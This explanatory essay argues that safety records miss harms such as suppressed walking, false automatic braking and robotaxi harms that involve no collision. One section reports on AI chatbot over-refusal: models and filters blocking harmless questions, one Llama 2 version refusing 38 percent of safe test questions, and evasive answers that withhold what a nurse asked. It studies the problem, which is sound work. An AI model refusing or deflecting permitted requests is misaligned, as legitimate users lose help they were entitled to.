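Suppose that 100 children walk to a school and drivers hit 2 of them in a year. Traffic then grows, and the parents of 90 children start driving them. The next year, drivers hit 1 of the 10 who still walk. The number of children hit has halved, and the rate per pupil has fallen from 2 percent to 1 percent. But the risk to a child who walks has risen from 2 percent to 10 percent. The collision record does not show that 90 children have lost the chance to walk to school, or that their parents have lost time driving them.

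The collision count would also have halved if the town had made the street safer and all 100 children had kept walking. An official who saw only the count could not tell these two outcomes apart.

A road's safety record can improve if the most fragile people are the first to stop walking there. In Smart Growth America's *The absence of crashes does not equal the presence of safety* (2024), the road-safety researcher Seth LaJeunesse notes that a 70-year-old hit at 20 mph is about five times as likely to die as a 20-year-old. If a road deters older people from walking, deaths could therefore fall sharply even if traffic doesn't slow down.

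*Children's Freedom and Safety* (Hillman and Adams, 2023) reports that road accidents in Britain were killing half as many children each year by about 1990 as in 1923, although traffic had grown more than 25-fold. Deaths relative to traffic had fallen by more than 98 percent. Hillman and Adams call such statistics misleading because children had also become much less free to travel by themselves.

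### The evidence from *One False Move*

*The demise of the free-range child*, by the geographer John Adams, describes the research behind that claim. In 1971, Mayer Hillman surveyed English schoolchildren about what they could do without an adult, such as playing in the street, cycling, visiting friends and getting to school. In 1990, Hillman and Adams went back to the same schools, and they published the results with John Whitelegg as *One False Move*. According to *Children's independent mobility*, a paper on the younger group, the study covered pupils aged 7 to 11 and 11 to 15, and their parents' views of the danger.

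The share of seven- and eight-year-olds who got to school without an adult fell from 80 percent in 1971 to 9 percent in 1990. Both figures come from the same schools, so the drop is less likely to reflect differences between places, although the families living near a school can change in 19 years.

The figures measure children's independence, which differs somewhat from their exposure to traffic. A child who walks with a parent is still on the street, though probably safer. The surveys also do not go back to 1923, so nobody can combine them with the death figures to calculate how the risk per walk changed. They show only that the fall in deaths is weak evidence of safer streets, because children were spending less time alone on them.

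*Children's independent mobility* (Shaw, Watson and colleagues, 2013) reports a 2010 repeat of the English survey. The survey's measures include whether children may cross roads, travel home from school, take buses, cycle and go out after dark without an adult. Davis, in *Further evidence of declining independent mobility among children in England*, reports that the share of children with one of these permissions fell from 35 percent in 1990 to 25 percent in 2010. Adults accompanied children on 62 percent of weekend journeys in 2010, up from 41 percent in 1971.

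Hillman and Adams name parents' fear of traffic as the principal cause of the decline. This is hard to establish from surveys taken decades apart, because much else changed in between. More families had cars, which made it easier to drive a child to school. Some children may have lived further from their schools, and ideas about good parenting may have shifted. Parents can say what worries them but may not know what they would have allowed on a quieter street.

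O'Brien, Jones and colleagues found in *Children's independent spatial mobility in the urban public realm* that children had more freedom in a new town than in London, and that girls and minority ethnic children had less than others. A boy and a girl on the same street face the same traffic, so parents must be weighing other things too. But the difference between boys and girls does not explain why children's freedom fell over time unless that difference also changed.

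Some causes of the decline in children's independent mobility may reinforce one another. Travelwest's *Declining Independent Mobility among children* reports that Shaw and colleagues blamed both the dominance of motor traffic and the loss of the protection that parents feel when other people are out walking. If they are right, each family that gives up walking because of traffic gives its neighbours another reason to do the same.

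The objection weakens the claim that traffic took away children's independence, but traffic could have caused a large loss without being the main cause. If it explained only a quarter of the fall from 80 to 9 percent, it would still have ended independent journeys to school for about 18 in every 100 children of that age. The objection is an even weaker defence of the death count as a measure of danger, because fewer children die on the streets when fewer of them are there, whether their parents fear cars or strangers.

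### Measures that could register suppressed walking

Hospital data cannot measure the journeys people don't make, because someone who stays at home has no injury to treat. Near-miss counts omit these journeys too. In *Simulating the Unseen*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue that crash-prediction models should learn from near misses, partly because police reports leave out so many minor crashes. Near misses are much more common than crashes, but a street where nobody walks has no near misses involving pedestrians.

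Risk per walker would show the fivefold increase in the school example. To calculate it, a town would need to know how many children walk, which few crash databases record. The town could get this number from repeated street counts, and use travel surveys to learn who walks, how far and whether an adult goes with them. Risk per walker would still leave out the other 90 children, so the town would have to report the number of walkers as a separate result as well as using it as the denominator.

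Walking can also decline for harmless reasons, such as a new bus route. To find out whether danger is responsible, a town can ask people which roads they avoid and why. LaJeunesse recommends this, along with treating vehicle speed as a main measure of safety. A town can measure speed even on a road where nobody dares to walk. But speed is only a proxy, because a slow road with constant traffic can be just as hard for a child to cross as a fast one.

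A stronger test would slow or divert traffic on some streets and compare them with similar streets left unchanged. If many more people started walking on the quieter streets, danger had probably been keeping them away. The collision count might then rise. If the school's street became as safe as it once was and all 90 children returned, the number hit each year would go from 1 back to 2, and an agency judged on that number would appear to have failed.

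## Safeguards judged by what they stop

An automated safeguard's record often improves when it acts on weaker evidence, because evaluators count the dangerous events it stops but seldom count the times it acts for no reason. Two such safeguards are automatic emergency braking (AEB) and the filter that blocks a chatbot's answer to a dangerous question.

### The arithmetic of false activations

A safeguard has to act on uncertain signs, so its designers choose how strong the evidence must be before it acts. Lowering this threshold raises sensitivity, the share of real emergencies in which the safeguard acts, but usually lowers specificity, the share of safe moments in which it does nothing. A car that braked constantly would have perfect sensitivity, but nobody could drive it.

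How often an activation is false also depends on the base rate, which is how common real emergencies are. If p is the base rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, then a share ps of all moments are emergencies that the safeguard catches, and a share (1 − p)(1 − c) are safe moments in which it acts anyway. Dividing the second by the first gives

False activations per true activation = (1 − p)(1 − c) / (ps)

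Suppose a real emergency occurs once per million minutes of driving, and automatic emergency braking (AEB) catches 95 percent of emergencies but activates falsely once every 10,000 minutes. Even with the resulting specificity of 99.99 percent, a million minutes of driving would include about 100 false activations and 0.95 true ones, or about 105 false activations for each true one. Someone who drives an hour a day would have the car brake unnecessarily every five or six months and face a real emergency about once in 46 years.

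The next table varies the threshold, again with invented figures.

| Threshold | Emergencies caught | False activations per million minutes | False activations per true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 10 | 12.5 |
| Medium | 95% | 100 | 105 |
| Low | 99% | 1,000 | 1,010 |

A manufacturer that looks only at emergencies caught will choose the low threshold. Per million minutes, it catches 0.04 more emergencies than the medium threshold but causes 900 more false activations, so it is worth choosing only if a missed emergency does more than 22,500 times as much harm as a false activation. That may be true if the emergency would kill someone and the false activation only spills a coffee, but it is much less likely if some false activations cause crashes.

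If more than about 4 percent of drivers switched off the low-threshold system in annoyance, it would catch fewer emergencies than the medium-threshold one. The count of activations is even more misleading if a company treats each one as a prevented crash. At the medium threshold, the company would claim 101 prevented crashes per million minutes when the true number was less than one.

### How many crashes automatic braking prevents

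AEB does prevent many crashes. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) cites IIHS estimates that it cuts front-to-rear crashes by 50 percent and that the pedestrian version cuts pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27 percent. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, through which carmakers share data with NHTSA, published a larger analysis in January 2025. It found that AEB reduced front-to-rear crashes by 49 percent, with newer systems doing somewhat better than older ones, but reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by only 9 percent.

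Jessica Cicchino of IIHS found in *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk* (2022) that braking systems with pedestrian detection reduced pedestrian crashes in daylight and on lit roads at night, but made no detectable difference on unlit roads. According to NHTSA, 77 percent of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, so a percentage reduction in all pedestrian crashes probably overstates the reduction in deaths.

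These estimates come from real crashes, so they already include the effect of drivers who pay less attention because they trust the car to brake. Even if that reliance causes some frontal crashes, AEB prevents enough others that the net reduction is still large. The estimates cover false activations less well. A car that brakes for no reason may get hit from behind, and an analyst who counts only crashes in which AEB cars hit something ahead will miss that collision.

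Ignoring a safeguard's side effects can inflate its measured benefit. Analysts who lack mileage data sometimes use crashes in which a car is struck from behind as a stand-in for how much people drive it. Suppose that automatic emergency braking halves a model's frontal crashes but makes it 5 percent more likely to be struck from behind. The analyst would conclude that people drove the equipped cars 5 percent more, and would report a 52 percent reduction in frontal crashes instead of 50 percent.

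### What is known about needless braking

Nobody has a good estimate of how often AEB activates falsely. NHTSA said in a second notice under the same title, published in November 2024, that current systems do activate falsely but that it lacked the data to say how often. The agency has investigated several models for false activations, and manufacturers have recalled vehicles because unexpected braking could lead to a rear-end collision.

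Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that NHTSA began investigating certain Freightliner trucks in 2023 after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road. In some cases the truck stopped completely in a traffic lane. Other truckers told regulators that shadows from overpasses, or guardrails on a bend, had triggered their brakes. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* describes a false activation on a snowy Michigan highway that made a truck jackknife and nearly crash into the median.

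The reports show that false activations can be dangerous, but nobody can tell from 18 complaints how common they are without knowing how far the trucks travelled. Most mild events also go unreported, since few drivers write to a regulator about a moment of unexpected braking. Heavy trucks take longer to stop than cars and carry loads that shift, so their record is weak evidence about cars.

Some evidence suggests that most drivers leave AEB on. In a survey published in 2017, IIHS researchers checked cars that owners had brought to dealers for servicing. Front crash prevention was on in 93 percent of them, compared with 51 percent for systems that help a driver stay in lane. Most owners evidently tolerated whatever false activations they had experienced. But the survey covered early systems, and a more sensitive one might annoy more people.

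### How the American standard tests braking

In May 2024, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, the U.S. standard for automatic emergency braking (AEB) that Congress had called for in 2021. Nearly all new cars already had some form of AEB, because carmakers had promised it in 2016 and NHTSA had rewarded it in its consumer ratings. But the promise covered only low speeds, and NHTSA notes that most deaths and injuries happen in crashes above 25 mph.

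eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* sets out tests for light vehicles, including pickups, up to 10,000 pounds. In the simplest test, a car approaches a stationary dummy vehicle at any speed from 10 to 80 km/h. Testers hold the car's speed steady from five seconds before the expected impact, which at 80 km/h is about 111 metres away. The car has to warn the driver and then stop by itself without touching the dummy. At 70 to 100 km/h, a tester also presses the brake pedal one second after the warning, and the system has to add whatever braking is still needed. In other tests, the vehicle ahead is moving slowly or brakes suddenly.

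Pedestrian tests use adult and child mannequins, in daylight and in near-total darkness. In the dark, testers use both low and high beams. A car fails if it makes any contact with a mannequin. Consumer Reports notes that the standard does not require automatic emergency braking (AEB) to detect cyclists or motorcyclists, so a car could pass every test and never brake for either. The tests also take place on a dry track in clear weather.

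Two more tests check for false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those road crews lay over trenches. In the other, according to *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* by the test-equipment maker 4activeSystems, it drives between two vehicles outside its path. The car passes if the system adds less than 0.25 g of deceleration, which would slow it by about 5 mph each second.

These two tests can catch a system that mistakes a metal plate or a parked car for an obstacle, but they can't measure how often a system activates falsely on ordinary roads. Even 500 hours of representative driving without a false activation would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the rate was below about one per 167 hours.

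NHTSA considered a requirement that would have produced such evidence. Cars would have had to store data whenever AEB cut their speed by more than 20 km/h. IIHS and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, supported it. Consumer Reports wanted the recordings in addition to the false activation tests. Several manufacturers and suppliers objected. Volkswagen argued that investigators would usually need camera footage to judge whether the car had been right to brake, and that most current vehicles could not store it. NHTSA dropped the idea but noted that it can demand whatever data manufacturers already collect. Volkswagen's objection is a real difficulty, but even without video, the agency could have learned from the recordings how often cars brake hard by themselves, and investigators could have followed up a sample.

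The standard also bars manufacturers from providing a control that turns AEB off or weakens it below the required performance, with exceptions for police vehicles, towing and certain off-road settings. This protects pedestrians from drivers who would switch AEB off because they find it annoying, but it also takes away the driver's simplest remedy if the system keeps braking unnecessarily. To reduce misplaced trust, the car must show a warning when it detects that AEB is faulty or a sensor is blocked.

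### An assumption of no extra false activations

NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 nonfatal injuries a year. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, gives the agency's cost estimate as $354 million a year and its estimate of net benefits over the vehicles' lifetimes as $5.82 billion to $7.26 billion. That makes the benefits 17 to 21 times the costs.

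This calculation assumes that false activations will be no more common under the standard than they are now, so it adds no cost for them. Carmakers told NHTSA that the assumption was wrong. Toyota argued that avoiding contact at high speed requires the car to brake earlier, before it is clear what the driver ahead intends to do. Volkswagen made a similar point about pedestrians, who often change course to avoid a car. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, submitted simulations in which a car had to respond within 0.35 seconds to miss a pedestrian who stepped out from behind an obstruction. The group said that a driver following behind could not react that fast and would probably hit the braking car.

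The ban on any contact adds to the pressure to brake early. NHTSA refused to let a car pass with, say, five successful runs out of seven. A car that avoids contact 99 percent of the time has about a 60 percent chance of getting through 50 independent runs without a failure. Manufacturers therefore need a margin, which they can get by lowering the threshold for braking or by using better sensors and stronger brakes, which don't have to increase false activations.

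NHTSA called the carmakers' claims largely speculative because no carmaker had supplied data showing that false activations would increase. It added that its estimate left out some benefits, including avoided damage and congestion. If a particular model brakes falsely too often, the agency can order a recall. The Alliance replied that this was unfair to manufacturers. It compared false activations to the injuries from early high-powered air bags, saying those injuries resulted from meeting a federal standard. NHTSA rejected the comparison, saying that those air bags had to inflate with dangerous force to comply, while the AEB standard does not require a car to brake for an obstacle that is not there.

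The agency is right that the objection came without evidence, but it also had no evidence for its own assumption that false activations were unlikely to increase enough to cancel the benefits. That depends on how many the standard would add per minute of driving, which nobody has measured. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, or 6.6 trillion minutes at an average of 30 mph. If the standard eventually added one false activation per 10,000 minutes across all vehicles, there would be about 660 million more each year, and an average cost of about $9 each would cancel the lower estimate of net benefits. If it added one per 10 million minutes, each would have to cost about $8,800 to do so. The carmakers are in the best position to measure this rate, since they can collect data from the cars they have sold.

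Toyota and Volkswagen also proposed allowing contact at up to 10 km/h, which would let cars brake later. NHTSA calculated that in pedestrian crashes alone this would cause 2,192 more minor injuries, 34 more moderate or serious ones and one more death each year, at a cost of $179.1 million, or 4.9 percent of the benefits for pedestrians. Nobody could compare this loss with the false activations the change would prevent, because they had no estimate of those.

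### The proposed delay to 2031

The Alliance sued in January 2025 to block the standard, and the court put the case on hold the next month while the new administration reviewed it, according to the National Law Review. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for most manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. Small manufacturers and companies that finish or modify vehicles would have until September 2032, FenderBender reports. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA completes the new rule, though some trade publications described the change as final.

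NHTSA proposed the delay mainly because the technology has improved more slowly than it expected. *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031* (Jacob, 2026) reports that in preliminary tests of 2025 models, automatic emergency braking (AEB) did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. NHTSA fears that manufacturers would be unable to certify, and therefore sell, some vehicles. The Alliance welcomed the proposal but says the standard itself would make cars brake unpredictably and wants it changed. SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes* reports that the agency has also asked for data on the dangers of unexpected braking.

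CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that safety groups call the delay unnecessary. Some, including IIHS (2024), considered even the original deadline too generous when NHTSA issued the standard. When the industry sued, Consumer Reports' *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule* argued that NHTSA had already shown that cars could meet the requirements and had given manufacturers five years to improve their weaker systems.

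The test results partly support both sides. In NHTSA's 2023 tests, one car priced below average avoided contact in all but three tests. In those three, the vehicle ahead braked, and the car hit the target at about 5 km/h or less. IIHS found that the share of vehicles avoiding a stationary target at 70 km/h in every run rose from 10 percent of 2023 models to 56 percent of 2024 models. At that rate, many vehicles look able to comply by 2029. But one nearly successful car doesn't show that every pickup and van can comply, and the results for 2025 models suggest that many still fall short.

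If NHTSA's estimate of lives saved is right, two more model years of weaker AEB could lead to up to about 720 additional deaths over those vehicles' lifetimes, and fewer if manufacturers improve their systems anyway. The delay would be easier to justify if NHTSA used the time to require the recordings it dropped in 2024. Otherwise, the agency could still face the same disagreement about false activations in 2031, with no better way to settle it.

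### Refusals by AI language models

Developers train AI language models, the systems behind chatbots, to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as making a weapon. Many also run a classifier, a separate program that checks requests and answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. Either safeguard can stop a harmless request, which researchers call over-refusal.

Developers can send a model a list of dangerous requests and count how many harmful answers are blocked. Wrongful refusals are harder to see. A nurse who asks how much of a common painkiller damages the liver, and gets no answer, may look elsewhere or guess. The developer's log records only that the filter acted. If someone uses the number of blocked requests to measure harm prevented, they count her question as a success.

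Researchers usually measure over-refusal by asking models harmless questions that look dangerous. *XSTest* (Röttger et al., 2023) contains 250 such questions, including one about how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program. It also contains 200 unsafe questions, so that a model cannot do well by answering everything. One version of Meta's Llama 2 refused 38 percent of the safe questions outright.

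*OR-Bench* (Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses one language model to write harmful requests and rewrite them as harmless ones that still sound suspicious, and other models to check that the results are safe. This produced about 80,000 questions, including roughly 1,000 hard ones that several leading models had refused. Tested models that refused more of a separate set of harmful requests generally refused more harmless ones too, as the threshold table would predict, although some had a better trade-off than others.

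A refusal rate on such a test doesn't measure how often ordinary users get refused, because few people ask questions designed to look dangerous. The tests also consist mostly of single short questions, whereas a real user might spend an hour explaining a project before the model refuses. Deciding whether a question is harmless can also take judgement. Developers can train a model on the published questions, or on others like them, which may lower its refusal rate on the test without making it better at recognising unfamiliar harmless requests.

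Measurements on real conversations avoid some of these problems. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested a filter aimed at dangerous scientific information. It cut the success rate of a set of simulated attacks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. On a sample of ordinary conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. An earlier prototype had blocked attacks well but refused far too many harmless requests to be usable. The company's follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reported a refusal rate of 0.05 percent on real traffic.

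Base rates still matter at these levels. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is truly dangerous, that the filter stops 95 percent of those, and that all its other refusals are mistakes. At a false refusal rate of 0.38 percent, the filter refuses about 40 harmless requests for each dangerous one it stops. At 0.05 percent, it refuses about five. If dangerous requests are rarer, both ratios are worse, although a single answer that helped someone build a weapon could do more harm than a great many refusals.

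An average refusal rate can also hide which users are mistakenly refused. If one request in 1,000 comes from people doing legitimate work on dangerous diseases, and all the mistaken refusals fall on them, an overall rate of 0.05 percent means the filter refuses half of their requests. Developers could check for this by reporting refusal rates separately for the professions most likely to ask alarming questions.

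Developers have started to treat over-refusal as a fault to reduce. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it said the model made 45 percent fewer unnecessary refusals than its predecessor. OpenAI went further that August with GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) explains that OpenAI's earlier training taught models to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. The new method scores the answer instead, rewarding the model for being as helpful as it can within safety limits. A model asked about a chemical with ordinary and dangerous uses might explain how to store it safely but leave out details that would help someone misuse it.

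OpenAI reported that, in its own tests, the new method made its models safer and more helpful, especially on questions whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses. The change also makes refusal counts less informative, because a model can now give the nurse a polite paragraph about medicine safety without telling her the dose, and a test that counts only refusals will score that as a success.

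## Robotaxis: low crash rates and harms without a collision

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself, with nobody in the driver's seat. Operators and regulators judge robotaxis mainly by comparing their crashes per million miles with those of human drivers. The best evidence is on Waymo, a sister company of Google, whose cars crash much less often than human drivers do. But crash rates leave out harm that involves no collision, such as when a robotaxi stops in front of an ambulance and delays it.

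### Which crashes to compare

Police records miss many crashes by human drivers, but robotaxi companies have had to report far more of theirs. Since 2021, a NHTSA rule called the Standing General Order has required them to report crashes, and until June 2025 it covered almost any physical contact. One report described a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. A crash rate per mile based on all these reports would make robotaxis look worse than human drivers, whose similar scrapes go unrecorded.

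Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS, dealt with this by reading the reports. They merged duplicates among 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024, which left 977 incidents. They then removed incidents that happened off public roads, those in which a person was driving, those that were not really crashes, and two that had no usable description. This left 736 crashes across all companies.

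For each crash, the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. Without that condition, a light bump that broke a sensor and disabled the car would look like a serious crash. They counted any crash in which an airbag deployed as reportable and judged the rest by impact, damage and injuries. If two of the three researchers did not agree, all three discussed the case. They judged 80 crashes police-reportable, 79 possibly reportable and 577 not reportable. They counted the possible cases as reportable in their comparisons, which makes the robotaxis look less safe.

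Sixty-four of those 159 crashes involved a Waymo with no human driver. Waymo's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles in the period, so they had 1.28 such crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower (95 percent confidence interval, 60 to 75 percent lower).

The next table shows how much depends on the decision about what to count.

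| Driverless Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| Judged reportable or possibly reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| All in the study sample | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |

The last row is an unfair comparison because it compares robotaxi scrapes with only those human crashes that police recorded. Waymo would match the human rate if about 203 of its 372 crashes were reportable. For that to be true, Teoh and colleagues would have to have wrongly rejected 45 percent of the crashes they excluded. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement in the original data and found them in 68 percent of the crashes they had judged reportable and 16 percent of those they had rejected. If that 16 percent did belong in the count, Waymo's rate would still be about 44 percent below the human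 rate.

### Differences between cities and roads

| City | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

Two crashes in Austin are too few to support any conclusion. San Francisco is more puzzling because its human drivers appear to crash about half as often as those in Phoenix. Arizona has a lower damage threshold for reporting a crash, but Los Angeles has the same threshold as San Francisco and a much higher human crash rate. Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the San Francisco result. San Francisco's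 human crash rate also covers Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mostly in the city. If city streets are harder to drive, the study understates Waymo's advantage there.

The overall human crash rate weights each city by the miles people drove there, and nearly half of those miles were in Los Angeles or Austin. Weighting the cities by Waymo's miles instead lowers the human rate from 4.06 to 3.84 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate is 67 percent below that. The mix of cities therefore explains almost none of the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

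The mix of roads is harder to rule out. Driverless Waymos did not use freeways during the study period, so Teoh and colleagues excluded freeway crashes and miles from the human figures. But nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of the human crashes. Waymo may have done more of its driving on slow streets, which would tend to make its crashes less severe. The researchers could not correct for this because neither Waymo nor the federal government publishes miles by speed limit.

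The researchers could not study other companies' crash rates either, because only Waymo published the mileage they needed. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) points out that without mileage, researchers can't compare companies or technologies. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports 18 crashes in California this year for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Whether that is a good record depends on how far the cars drove. The evidence supports the claim that Waymos crash less often than human drivers on the streets where they operate, but it can't be used to judge a new competitor.

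### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes a longer record, covering 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver in five areas by the end of June 2026. It reports that its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes that injured anyone than human drivers would have had, and 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. The published figures imply that Waymo had three of these more serious crashes and that human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Even if the human figure is exactly right, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent because of chance alone.

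These figures include harm to people outside the car, which American star ratings leave out. Waymo reports seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected from human drivers, and nine that injured cyclists, compared with 65. The IIHS sample, with only three driverless Waymo crashes involving cyclists, was too small to confirm the difference for cyclists. It is consistent with anything from a crash rate 62 percent lower than that of human drivers to one nearly four times as high.

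Teoh and colleagues found 81 percent fewer injury crashes overall, close to Waymo's figure of 82 percent. The two sources differ much more on the crash rates of human drivers in particular cities. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo adjusts its benchmark towards the streets its cars use most, and also raises it to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates police never record. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, Waymo's overall reduction would be about 74 percent. Both adjustments are reasonable in principle, but a fivefold gap between benchmarks is a reason to distrust precise figures for a single city.

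The result also depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. Goodall (2021) points out that average crash rates include drunk and distracted driving, so a car that crashes at the average rate is "somewhere between drunk and sober". Robotaxis can also be compared with professional drivers. A group called Impact NYC has claimed that Waymos have a higher rate of serious crashes than New York's existing for-hire fleet, which the newsletter writer Andrew Miller calls wrong. Such a comparison needs the same definition of "serious" for both fleets, because when Waymo's total is three, reclassifying one crash changes its rate by a third.

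Some supporters of robotaxis would count only the crashes that the robotaxi was to blame for. Philip Koopman, an engineer who writes about automated vehicle safety, examines this argument in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was the main contributor, or might have been, in only 10 of its 64 crashes. Filtering by blame could leave out rear-end collisions that result from a robotaxi braking needlessly. If Waymos often braked needlessly, they should be rear-ended more than other cars. Teoh and colleagues found that they were rear-ended 40 percent less often, although the confidence interval just includes no difference.

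Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records do not list uninvolved vehicles. If a cyclist swerves around a stopped robotaxi and another car hits her, Waymo may have to report the crash to NHTSA, but it will not count toward the company's published crash rate.

### What crash and disengagement reports can support

The Standing General Order was mainly a tool for finding defects, and its crash reports are hard to use for anything else. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Some of that fall comes from a rule change in June 2025, when NHTSA raised the threshold for reporting damage. Teoh and colleagues, who applied one standard throughout, found a fall from 1.75 to 1.18 between 2023 and 2024. Raw totals can make safety appear to worsen when a fleet grows.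 Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, as it put many more cars on the road.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the types of crashes automated vehicles have with those in a national sample of police-recorded crashes. This comparison doesn't require mileage, which the reports lack, because it doesn't measure how often the vehicles crash. A language model sorted the reports' written descriptions into the same categories that federal researchers use for human drivers. The comparison covered 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and included every company that filed reports.

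The share of crashes involving a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on which crashes Jang treated as reportable. The share in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck, while the ratio for human drivers was one to one. These results are consistent with the lower crash rates that IIHS and Waymo found but cannot confirm them, because a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every kind would have the same mix.

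Jang also found several problems with the data. Waymo enters "none" as the driver type for a driverless car, while its rival Cruise entered "remote", so a researcher who selects "none" gets 455 Waymo crashes and one from any other company. Towing is an unreliable sign of severity because a company has to collect any car that cannot restart itself. Tow trucks removed only the automated vehicle in 791 crashes and removed the other vehicle in 159.

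About half of the driverless cars in these crashes had nobody inside. Somebody was hurt in 28 percent of the driverless-car crashes, compared with 66 percent of the human-driven ones. When Jang looked only at occupied cars, the driverless figure rose to 44 percent, so empty cars explain about two fifths of the gap in severity. Whether to correct for this depends on the question. Having nobody inside to injure is a real benefit, but it doesn't mean that a passenger is safer in a robotaxi.

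A deeper problem is that the companies write the descriptions. Structured data on where the vehicles touched showed that the automated vehicle struck the other one in 26 crashes, but the language model identified only seven of these from the text. Human readers might do better, but Teoh and colleagues relied on the same kind of text. Companies can also leave out details. In 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and NHTSA later found that Cruise had not fully reported the crash.

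California also publishes disengagement reports, which count how often a human safety driver took over from a car under test. Megan Lampinen, writing for Automotive World, gives older figures of 0.076 disengagements per 1,000 miles for Waymo and 0.082 for Cruise. Those rates work out to about 110 takeovers for Waymo and 68 for Cruise, too few to show a real difference between the companies. The reports can help a company see whether its own system is improving on the same roads. They are a poor basis for ranking companies, because a cautious safety driver takes over more often and a company can lower its rate by testing on easy roads. The measure also stops working once a company removes the safety driver, because there are no takeovers to count.

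### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Fatal crashes are so rare that a fleet can drive a very long way without one and still be no safer than people. Suppose that fatal crashes happen independently at an average rate of r per mile. The chance of having none in n miles is

P(0) = e^(−rn)

If that chance is below 5 percent, a driver with rate r would probably have had a fatal crash by now, so an evaluator can reject r as too high. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn = −ln(0.05) = 2.996, or

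r ≈ 3/n

Under the "rule of three", an evaluator who sees no events in n miles can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3/n per mile. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this rule to automated vehicles in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The American traffic death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that their rate was lower, automated vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (2.996, the unrounded 3, divided by that rate). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

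The requirement grows quickly if a death does occur.

| Fatal events observed | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

These distances are only enough to show that a fleet is no worse than the human average. To estimate the fleet's death rate to within 20 percent, an evaluator would need to observe about 96 fatal events, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

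Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's figure but were not free of deaths. The Los Angeles Times describes three fatal crashes involving a Waymo, which did not appear to be at fault in any of them. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) dates the earliest to January 2025, when a multi-vehicle collision in San Francisco involving an empty Waymo killed one person. A motorcyclist died in Arizona later that year after hitting a Waymo, and a pedestrian died in a crash in Dallas in August 2026. The Dallas crash falls outside Waymo's published record, which ends in June and does not cover that city.

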